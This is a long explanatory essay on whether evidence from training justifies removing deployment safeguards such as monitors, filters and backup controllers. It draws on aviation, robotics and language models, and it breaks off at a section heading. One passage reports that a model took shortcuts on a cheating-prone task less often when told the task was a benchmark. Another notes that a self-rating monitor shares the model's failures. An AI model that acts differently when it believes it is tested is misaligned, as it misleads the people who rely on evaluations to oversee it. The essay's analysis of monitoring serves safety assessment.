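# When Evidence from Training Justifies Removing a Safeguard in Deployment

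## Safeguards, training evidence and the argument for removal

Aircraft, robots, cars, medical software and language models often run with a deployment safeguard, meaning anything that checks, limits or overrides a system while it is in use. Examples include monitors, filters, backups and human supervisors. Safeguards cost money and interfere with the system's use, so as systems improve, the people responsible ask whether they can remove them. To answer, they have to judge how the system would behave without the safeguard, using evidence much of which comes from before release.

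Suppose engineers train a walking robot in simulation for millions of steps while software called a safety filter corrects any move that would carry it into an obstacle. By the end of training, the robot hardly ever collides with anything. The engineers now want to ship it without the filter, which needs computing time and good position estimates, because the robot has a small onboard computer and noisy sensors. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) made this choice in *CBF-RL*, where they sent a humanoid robot around obstacles and up stairs with no filter running. Whether the makers of another robot may do the same depends on exactly what its training has shown.

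### The parts of a safeguarded system

The robot's decisions come from a learned controller, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Nobody can tell from its weights what it will do in a new situation, so engineers surround it with simpler parts that they can check. A runtime monitor tracks the system in operation and raises an alarm or triggers an intervention. A backup controller does little except keep the system safe, for example by braking. A safety filter sits between the learned controller and the motors and replaces or corrects an unsafe action before it takes effect. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial for control engineers, treats these parts as one design, runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor and a backup controller bound the behaviour of an untrusted main controller.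 The safeguard works the same way whether the main controller is a neural network or a human pilot.

A system can be unsafe before anything has gone wrong. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup controller could still rescue the system from its present state. Suppose the brakes can slow the car by at most one metre per second every second. A car *d* metres from the wall, approaching at *v* metres per second, can still stop in time if *v*² ≤ 2*d*, so at eight metres its maximum safe speed is four metres per second. The monitor must act no later than this boundary, but acting much earlier would interrupt the system unnecessarily.

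The simplex design, introduced by Lui Sha and his colleagues, implements this as a switch. The main controller proposes a command, and the monitor checks whether the resulting state would stay within the region that the backup controller can handle. If it would, the command goes through; if not, the backup controller takes over. Sha (2008) points out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that the monitor only has to reject commands that might lead to instability. It doesn't have to determine whether a command is correct, which is often impossible. His example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft inside the region where a second controller, based on the 747's decades-old control laws, could fly it.

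Designs differ on what happens next. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional version, in which the backup controller keeps control for good, and proposes one that hands control back. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), the monitor also returns control to the neural network once it classifies the state as safe. Other filters never switch controllers and only adjust the robot's moves. The one that Yang and colleagues used in training limits the robot's speed towards an obstacle to a fixed multiple of the remaining distance, so that in theory the gap can shrink but never close. It leaves a move within the limit unchanged and gives any other move the smallest correction that satisfies the limit.

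Language models have counterparts to most of these parts. In refusal training, developers reward preferred answers and penalise harmful ones until the model declines dangerous requests. This changes the model itself, so it corresponds to the learned controller, not to the safeguards. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) calls the guarantees of refusal training statistical rather than formal, because the training examples are only a small sample of an effectively unlimited range of conversations. A classifier filter is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Before the AI company Anthropic brought its model Fable 5 back into service in July 2026, it added a classifier against one particular jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals. *Anthropic's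 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked that trick in over 99% of cases.

Logging with human review is slower. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes monitoring as detecting worrying behaviour and then triggering either an automatic safeguard or a human reviewer. Reviewers cannot read everything, so they need a way to select what to read. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude rates each conversation after every response and attaches a priority score for human review. With false alarms at 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the model rates itself, one fault could defeat both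 the model and its monitor, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Anthropic uses the method as one layer among several.

Language models lack a simple, verified backup controller. Their fallback is usually a refusal or an older model, and the classifiers that decide when to fall back are learned and make mistakes. Sha's principle of guarding something complex with something simple therefore applies only loosely, and a classifier filter deserves less trust than the monitor in an aircraft. Removing the filter gives up protection that is less certain, but the case for removal also cannot rely on a proven fallback.

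### Why anyone wants a safeguard gone

Loosening a safeguard can make a system safer if it stops false alarms that would lead people to switch the safeguard off. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rolls the aircraft level and pulls up when it predicts a crash. During its development, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the designers took this warning seriously enough to rank their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere", "prevent collisions". In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the study that the system should not act until less than about 1.5 seconds remained.

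With language models, the complaint is more often about delay and lost usefulness. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude to look for security holes in their own product and having the safeguards stop the work during a fix. The engineer adds that criminals use models without safeguards, which is a fair point to the extent that those models can do the same work. In *The safety penalty*, published on the blog of Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictions on the leading models hamper teams responding to attacks in real time. A personal grievance and a vendor's blog post do not establish how common the problem is, but the harm they describe is real, because a filter that stops a defender from fixing a security hole leaves it open.

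Safeguards also cost money to build, test and certify, and they add parts that can fail and that attackers can target. Some of these failures would not happen without the safeguard. Hobbs and colleagues note that a faulty navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, which is why the system checks its inputs. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable. Even a filter that keeps a robot clear of every obstacle can leave it circling or stuck short of its goal. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, aim to reduce this problem by tuning the filter and controller together.

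When a safety filter lowers performance, removing it is not always necessary. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy (the rule by which a learned controller picks its actions) can train and run under the same filter and still, in the long run, match one trained with the safety constraints in mind. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies the same approach to a robot game, keeping the filter on while the policy learns to choose moves that seldom trigger it. The proof weakens the claim that a filter must limit a good policy's performance, but it concerns ideal conditions and the limit of long training, so it does not help with a robot whose computer is too small to run the filter.

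### Four ways to reduce a safeguard

Operators can reduce a safeguard by removing it or by loosening its threshold. For example, F-16 pilots can select a "min" mode, which shrinks the safety margins for low flying but weakens protection. An AI company can raise the score at which a classifier filter blocks a request.

A third way is to exempt some users. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lifts certain blocks for approved security work. According to techtipsy, applicants wait several business days, show an identity document and give up any exemption from data retention. Anthropic therefore removes a filter but knows who the user is and has a record of what they did. When customers have zero-retention terms, misuse spread over many requests is hard to spot because the conversations aren't stored. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes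 a tool that flags such misuse while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. Exemptions can also apply to situations. For example, Auto GCAS does not activate during aerial refuelling or landing.

Finally, designers may never fit the safeguard. Hobbs and colleagues recommend omitting it where a simple controller will do, where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively, or where neither safety nor the mission depends on that controller. The advice is sensible, but an omission is easier to overlook than a removal because nobody has to sign off on it and there is no log of what the safeguard would have caught.

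### The argument for removal

Two kinds of evidence can support any of these steps. Training-time evidence is everything known about a system before release: training data and method, training results, tests, simulations and proofs. Operational evidence consists of records of how the system behaved in real use. Simulation can test a thousand crashes without risk to anyone, but its results are only as good as its model of the world. Operational evidence comes from real conditions, though usually with the safeguard switched on. A log of interventions, such as the record Auto GCAS has to keep of every activation, shows what the main controller was about to do, but we can only guess what would have happened if the safeguard had not intervened.

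Either kind of evidence applies to a particular operating domain, the stated conditions under which a system should work and under which its makers tested it. To use the evidence, the makers need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case covers the whole assembly. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) stress in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that good benchmark results for one model do not show that the machine it is part of behaves correctly or fails safely. Removing a safeguard therefore creates a different system, which the old safety case does not cover.

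The new one needs five premises:

1. The evidence shows the system with the safeguard off.
2. The tests cover the conditions of use.
3. There is enough evidence for the severity of the possible harm.
4. The system will not change, or behave differently from how it behaved in tests.
5. If removal proves a mistake, somebody will notice and restore the safeguard in time.

If all five premises hold, removing the safeguard is reasonable. A strong fifth premise makes up for some weakness in the third, because operators who can reverse a mistake before it hurts anyone can start with less evidence. If the first premise fails, however, the others cannot make up for it, because the evidence is then about a different system.

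The walking robot is in trouble at exactly that point. Its clean record belongs to the robot and the filter together. Yang and colleagues trained one simulated policy with a filter as its only protection, then tried it in 1,000 random environments. It succeeded in 98.8% of them with the filter on and in 38.7% with it off, which was worse than the 51.4% of a policy trained with no safety measures at all. This is filter dependence: a policy is safe with its filter on and markedly less safe with it off. (A policy that also lost reward in training whenever the filter had to step in managed 92.7% on its own, so the problem has remedies.)

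Coverage can also fail in ways that are harder to notice. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, gives the hypothetical example of a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. The robot's internal model loses track of the obstacle, its planner picks the path that appears clear, and by the time the error shows, there is no room to stop. This robot would have passed a test programme that included no hidden obstacles. It might also have passed in a simulator that loses track of obstacles in the same way, which is why the survey calls for an evaluator that is sufficiently independent of the system under test.

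The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a failure could do. A thousand clean runs may be enough for a robot that can at worst dent a table. Commercial aviation standards require the most serious failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log that many hours, so test flights alone cannot show that the standard is met.

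Even when the tests were sound, a system may behave differently in use. The researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made hardly any difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%), so a test method that was adequate for one release gave misleading results for the next. Peralice calls the result tentative, and another study found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI and found that all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. If that pattern were reliable, test results would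 err on the side of caution and removal would be easier to defend. Because the gap can go either way, a company has to measure it for the model it plans to release.

The last premise requires that people notice a mistaken removal in time to restore the safeguard. With language models, noticing can take a long time. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has, since June 2026, uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. In flight, even immediate notice may come too late. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, saw the dive and called three times for him to recover, but the pilot was unconscious and could not respond. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000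 feet above the ground. If the Air Force had removed the system the month before, the instructor would have seen the mistake as it happened, but nobody could have restored the safeguard in time.

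## How much evidence removing a monitor demands

If nobody could reverse the removal of a monitor in time, the decision to remove it has to rest on evidence gathered beforehand. The amount of evidence needed depends on how rarely the system must fail. The usual starting point is a test record with no failures.

### Clean runs and the rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, a result is implausible if its chance is below 5%, so the largest plausible *p* after *n* clean trials satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so the largest plausible *p* is about 3/*n*.

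Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A robot with 1,000 collision-free runs may still collide as often as about once in every 333 runs. Drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

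For a machine that runs continuously, hours of operation replace trials. Showing that a system meets commercial aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours therefore takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for a single aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours if the engineers left the fault in place. If they fixed it, they would have a new program, and strictly speaking its record would start at zero.

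Two 1993 papers drew the conclusion for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Software that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and even testing 10,000 copies at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one. They also asked whether a record of steady bug-fixing could reduce the testing time. In one program, five fixes had cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

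Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, for an observer with no prior opinion, *t* hours without failure give only even odds of another *t* hours without failure. Someone who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe the system is that reliable before the test begins. They did not think the aviation target unreasonable, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure across 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. They also accepted that years of use in many copies have shown some products to be very reliable, but argued that nobody can establish this in advance by testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical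 software, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What a simple second channel is worth

Testing alone cannot reach such targets, so engineers add a second channel and try to count it toward the target. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands (occasions on which a channel has to act) would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test of that assumption, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

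*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case in which multiplication is legitimate. The work began with the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, where either of two systems, called channels, could shut down the reactor. The main channel ran about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly call it faultless, and its target was one failure in 1,000 demands. The other was hard-wired and so simple that its designers might have claimed it had no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby therefore estimate the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, rather than how often it fails. A perfect channel is one that will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs.

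The proof is short. The whole system fails on a demand only if the main channel fails and the simple one does too, and the simple one can fail only if it is imperfect. Assume the worst, that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the main channel does. The chance of joint failure is then at most the chance that the main channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect. Imperfection is a fixed fact about a design, the same on every demand, so once we know the main channel's failure rate, it tells us nothing further about whether that channel will fail this time. The two probabilities therefore multiply:

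P(system fails) ≤ P(main channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect)

Suppose the main channel fails once in 1,000 demands and assessors see a 1 in 100 chance that the simple channel is imperfect. The bound on the pair's failure rate is then 1 in 100,000 demands. If the operator removes the simple channel, only the main channel's rate of 1 in 1,000 remains. By the rule of three, about 3,000 failure-free demands support that rate. Showing that the main channel alone achieves 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000, and the channel would have to be a hundred times more reliable than anyone had yet shown. The evidence for the simple channel consisted largely of proof and analysis of its small design, and none of it applies to the complex main channel.

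The same reasoning applies to a runtime monitor that watches a continuously running controller. If the controller fails once in a million hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the rate of undetected failures is at most one in a billion hours. A thousand machines could gather the three million hours needed to support the controller's figure in about four months, but they would need 340 years to support the billion-hour figure without the monitor.

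A monitor can also do harm by acting when it should not. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 whose pilots were recovering from a series of stalls in May 1997. A monitor classified the aircraft's real but extreme roll rate as faulty data and triggered a reset that blanked the main cockpit displays. The monitor worked as specified, but the specification was wrong for that situation. Removing a monitor lowers the total risk if its false alarms do more harm than the failures it catches would. If a missed failure is as bad as 10,000 false alarms and the controller fails once in a million hours, the two harms are equal at one false alarm every 100 hours. Few arguments for removal include this comparison, although it could support them.

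### Common-cause failure

The multiplication is not valid if a single cause can make both channels fail, such as a broken sensor that both rely on or a shared misunderstanding of what the system has to do. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a separate term for common-cause failure. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible and cautious value, which is also the limit that UK nuclear guidance recommends for such claims. With that term the example comes to about 2 in 100,000, and matching it by testing alone would take 150,000 clean demands rather than 300,000. The term also limits the benefit of improving the channels. If the main channel's failure probability and the simple channel's chance of imperfection were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

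A common cause of failure can get past careful designers, as it did on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The "healthier" of two computers controlled the pumps, but on this flight it could not transmit its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both pump computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby guess that this rule was meant to avoid false alarms. Both the pumping and the warning failed because the design relied on the same mistaken idea of what made a pump computer healthy.

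Common causes of failure can also weaken the case for keeping a monitor. If the common-cause term in the example were 1 in 1,000, the simple channel would at best halve the total failure probability, and removing it would add little risk. An operator making this argument has to show that the two channels fail together, which would also show that the system was always less safe than its makers believed.

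### Why a learned monitor earns less credit

The two-channel result applies even if the main channel is a neural network rather than conventional software, provided that somebody has measured its failure rate in representative conditions. The claim that the monitor is possibly perfect is harder to support because the monitor's design must be simple enough to verify.

A learned monitor is a poor candidate for perfection. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) treats a car's safety monitor as a classifier and assumes that its error rate cannot be zero, partly because an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets found persistent errors. Anthropic's classifier against one jailbreak is an impressive filter that blocked over 99% of cases, but if it misses even one case, it is imperfect.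 Its probability of imperfection is then 1, so the bound on the failure rate of the model and monitor together is the failure rate of the model alone.

The classifier can still be useful, but how useful depends on how often it fails on the inputs that defeat the model, which has to be measured. Testers have to run the pair through the full 300,000 trials to support a joint failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and the result is weak evidence of how the pair would perform against attackers who search for inputs that defeat both. The two may fail on many of the same inputs if they share training data, and on even more if a model rates its own conversations.

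Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, are more hopeful and propose "possible perfection" as a goal for networks too, but they mean only that developers should eliminate the errors that come from the choice of architecture and from training. The remaining errors, where the right answer is itself uncertain, would still count as failures under Littlewood and Rushby's definition. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, extend the two-channel result to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which has a negligible chance of failing. A classifier that misses one attack in 200 fails far too often to qualify.

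### Starting from prior confidence

The rule of three leaves out what engineers know before testing starts, which usually includes something about who built the system, how it was built and what analysis found. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which can use such knowledge to shorten the test.

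Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend such a detailed prior. In the conservative version, the assessor makes only one limited statement, such as 90% confidence that the developers met their target. The assessor then uses the prior that gives the lowest final confidence among all those that fit the statement.

Say the developers aimed for a failure probability of *p*₁, the assessor has confidence *a* that they achieved it, and the operator wants to claim a looser bound *b*. The least favourable prior puts the whole of *a* on *p*₁, the worst value that still meets the target. It puts the remaining 1 − *a* just above *b*, where a system that breaks the claim is most likely to pass the test anyway. After *n* clean demands, confidence in the claim is at least

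*a*(1 − *p*₁)ⁿ / [*a*(1 − *p*₁)ⁿ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

Take the figure from the worked example, 1 in 100,000, as the claim, and suppose the developers aimed for 1 in a million. The formula then gives these requirements for 95% confidence:

| Prior confidence that the developers met their target | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 94% | 21,000 |

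The rule of three required 300,000 demands. Its 95% does not mean quite the same thing, but the numbers of demands can be fairly compared. An assessor who starts at 90% needs little more than a quarter of that number, while one who starts at even odds needs about as many. Four more percentage points of judgement, from 90% to 94%, reduce the number by another 62,000, so a great deal depends on whether anyone can justify the starting figure.

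Littlewood and Strigini doubted that development quality could justify much confidence. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which would be a very useful entry in the table. But hardly any method has ten past products that have been shown to reach such a target, and there is no accepted way to measure whether the next project is similar enough to count. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) raises the same concern about applying knowledge from earlier vehicles, because even small changes to a system can significantly alter its behaviour.

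For neural networks the objection is stronger. Zhao, Banks and colleagues suggest that one way to get a prior is to verify mathematically that the network's decision stays the same within a small distance of each known input. If the verified regions cover all but a small fraction of the inputs the network will receive in use, that fraction is an upper limit on its error rate. The assessor must then allow for flaws in the verification tool and for neighbouring inputs that should have received different answers. With camera images or free text, the verified regions would also cover very few of the inputs the system will receive. Zhao, Banks and colleagues list connecting other development work to an error rate as an open problem, and they expect to need expert judgement and experience with similar networks. On that basis, 90% confidence that a network fails less than once in a million demands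 is hard to defend, and an honest assessor's confidence may be close to the row of the table that shows no saving.

### Failures, changed conditions and linked tests

Recent work on learned systems in cars examines what happens to such confidence when the record is less tidy. In one scenario from Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper, an assessor has reached 95% confidence in a car's monitor after a long clean run, and then the monitor fails once. Suppose the log shows that this was a false alarm, and the assessor has assumed only that the monitor's overall error rate is above zero. Worst-case confidence drops to nothing, and no number of further clean runs can restore it. The assumption leaves open that a good monitor never raises false alarms and errs only by missing dangers, in which case this cannot be a good monitor. An assessor whose log records merely "one failure" calculates a finite number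 of extra runs and regains confidence, on the strength of knowing less. (Evidence that both kinds of error have a minimum rate makes recovery possible for the better-informed assessor too.)

An operator planning to remove a safeguard therefore needs logs that record the type of each failure and enough detail to reconstruct what would have happened without the safeguard. Salako and Muhammad use this reconstruction to tell a justified intervention from a false alarm.

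Removing a safeguard also changes the conditions that produced the old record. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of a record survives a much milder change, from winter to summer driving with the same car in the same city. For an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and more winter driving soon stops helping. Removing a safeguard is a harder case because the operator still has to prove that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones.

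All of these calculations assume independent trials, or something close to that, but consecutive decisions by one car on one road are hardly independent. In 2020, Zhao, Banks and colleagues wrote that they believed this matters little when failures are rare, though they wanted further study. Salako and Zhao (2022) contradict this in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warning that in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can produce seriously misplaced confidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, add that the method is conservative only relative to the chosen statistical model and the particular claim. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, surprisingly,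 where prior evidence is weak, more failure-free runs can eventually lower a cautious assessor's confidence, because a mediocre system whose successes came in streaks would also produce a long run without failures.

Removing a monitor in stages reduces the evidence needed at each step. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper describes an earlier proposal called "confidence bootstrapping", in which operators limit exposure at first and extend it as safe operation strengthens the prediction for the next period. For an operator with no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the chance of a further *s* failure-free hours after *t* failure-free hours as *t*/(*t* + *s*), so 95% confidence that the next 1,000 hours will be failure-free requires 19,000 such hours beforehand. Those hours have to show how the system behaves without its safeguard, and the operator has to be able to tolerate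 the 5% chance of a failure in the next stage.

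## Robots trained with a safety filter and run without it

In simulation, researchers can easily collect hours of operation without a safeguard, because crashes do no damage and the safety filter can be switched off at will. Robotics therefore has tests of the same trained policy with its filter on and off, which most fields lack. The two results are sometimes almost equal and sometimes very different, and researchers can't tell which to expect from the filter-on result alone.

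### The barrier filter and its penalty

Yang and colleagues build their filter on a control barrier function. This is a function *h* of the robot's position that is positive where the robot is safe, zero on the boundary and negative where it is unsafe. In their navigation task, *h* is the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle or wall. The filter's speed limit, a fixed multiple of the remaining distance, then becomes a condition on *h*:

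d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

If *h* falls as fast as the condition allows, it decays as e^(−α*t*) and never reaches zero, so a robot that starts in a safe place and always obeys the condition stays safe. For *h* to be a control barrier function, the robot must be able to obey the condition from every safe position, which it can always do here by standing still.

For a robot that sets its own velocity *v*, the rate of change of *h* is *a*·*v*, where *a* is the gradient of *h* and points in the direction in which the gap grows fastest. The filter is then a single formula:

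- if *a*·*v* ≥ −α*h*, execute *v*;
- otherwise, execute *v* + (−α*h* − *a*·*v*) *a*/‖*a*‖².

Suppose α is 2 per second and the robot is half a metre from a pillar, so it may approach at no more than 1 metre per second. The policy proposes 1.5 metres per second towards the pillar and 0.4 sideways. The filter adds 0.5 metres per second away from the pillar and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. This correction requires only a comparison and an addition, not optimisation software, which matters when 4,096 simulated robots train at once.

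The guarantee applies to an idealised robot that moves at exactly the velocity it commands and corrects itself continuously. Yang and colleagues prove that in a simulator that advances in short steps, the gap can fall below the ideal curve by at most an error that shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. The proof does not cover the legs and momentum of a real humanoid.

During training, the policy also receives a penalty whenever the filter corrects it. One part of the penalty is the amount by which the proposal broke the limit, which is 0.5 in the example. The other part grows with the size of the correction but never exceeds 1, and here it is 0.63. In the navigation task, Yang and colleagues multiply the sum by 100, so this proposal would lose the policy 113 points. Progress towards the goal adds at most 20 points per step, so a policy that relies on the filter to slow it down will score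 badly.

### What 1,000 random environments showed

The filter-dependent policy that Yang and colleagues tested in 1,000 random environments was one of four they trained to separate the effects of the filter and the penalty. They trained one policy with both, one with only the filter, one with only the penalty, and one with neither, then counted how often each reached its goal.

| Training | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
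|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter alone | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty alone | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policies in the top two rows failed 10 and 12 times with the filter on, a difference that could easily be chance, but 73 and 613 times with it off. Someone who saw only the filter-on results would have no reason to prefer either policy, and might deploy the one that fails in most environments once the filter is removed.

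The penalty accounted for nearly all of a policy's ability to stay safe without the filter. Adding the filter during training raised filter-off success by less than one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance. Policies trained with the filter did learn faster and avoid safety violations during training. The filter may also have made them more robust. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the policy trained with both kept a success rate of 91.7% without the filter, while the penalty-only policy dropped to 87.6%.

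Yang and colleagues describe the policy trained with both as having internalised safety. That is true compared with the filter-only policy, but the policy trained with both still failed about seven times as often without the filter as with it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious a failure would be. The 51.4% for training with neither is also a weak baseline, because that policy's direct penalty for a collision was only 1 point. The study reports one success rate per training method and doesn't show how much the rate varies across repeated training runs.

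### The humanoid tests

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real machine with no filter. In one test, the velocity command directed the robot into obstacles, which it located by camera and treated as cylinders. The robot changed its velocity and went around them. On stairs, the barrier function measured the distance from the swinging foot to the next riser. The robot climbed a staircase of wooden pallets, concrete stairs outdoors and stairs with risers 30 centimetres high. On the high stairs, a robot running a policy trained without the filter and penalty caught its feet and stumbled.

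These tests show that such a policy can work outside simulation, but not how often it fails. Yang and colleagues do not report how many runs they made or how many ended in a fall or collision, so we can't use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. They also did not run the same policy on the robot with the filter on, so we can't tell how much safety, if any, was lost by removing it. The comparison on the high stairs shows that the training method beats ordinary training, but a better-trained robot could still be safer with a filter than without one.

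### 880 agents and ten seeds

In an earlier and larger study, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) looked for filter dependence in 880 agents. They trained the agents in 88 configurations, using ten random seeds for each (numbers that fix the chance events in training, such as the network's starting weights). They then tested each agent 100 times with runtime assurance on and 100 times with it off, and called an agent dependent if its reward and success dropped significantly with it off.

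Their hardest tasks were simulated spacecraft dockings in two and three dimensions. A small craft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The safeguard enforces a speed limit that tightens as the craft gets closer. Both versions compared below are simplex designs: one decides when to switch by simulating the next few moments, the other by checking the craft's state against a safe region defined in advance. These are the average success rates for agents that learned with PPO, the algorithm that Yang and colleagues also used:

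| Task | Safeguard's check | Penalty for interventions | Safeguard on | Safeguard off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | Simulation | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | Simulation | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | Simulation | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | Simulation | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 2D docking | Predefined region | No | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 2D docking | Predefined region | Yes | 0.88 | 0.89 |

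The penalised agents did no worse without the safeguard in three dimensions, but in two dimensions, with the same kind of safeguard and the same penalty, their success fell by more than a third. The penalty was only 0.001 points per intervention, against 1 point for docking, and Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of its size to later work. Its size cannot fully explain the drop, because the same penalty worked well with the predefined region. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a penalty has prevented dependence on a safeguard just because it did so in a closely related task.

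The unpenalised agents in the fifth row of the table flew unsafely without the safeguard, even though they docked almost as often as with it and their reward did not drop. By the study's definition, they were not dependent on it. But the safeguard had intervened on an average of 242 of the 349 steps in each attempt, and without it the agents broke a speed limit on 155 of 230 steps, flying dangerously and slowing down in time to reach the target. The penalised agents in the last row were far safer, breaking a limit on only about one step in 700, though the two groups' success rates differed by six percentage points.

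Dependence on the filter also varied with the random seed. Hamilton and colleagues found that even in the configurations with the largest drops, some agents had not become dependent, and they attribute the difference to chance. An average success rate of 0.34 could come from ten agents that each dock a third of the time, or from three or four that nearly always dock and six or seven that almost never do. An operator who picks one agent therefore needs to know that agent's own success rate.

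### Why training leaves unsafe proposals in place

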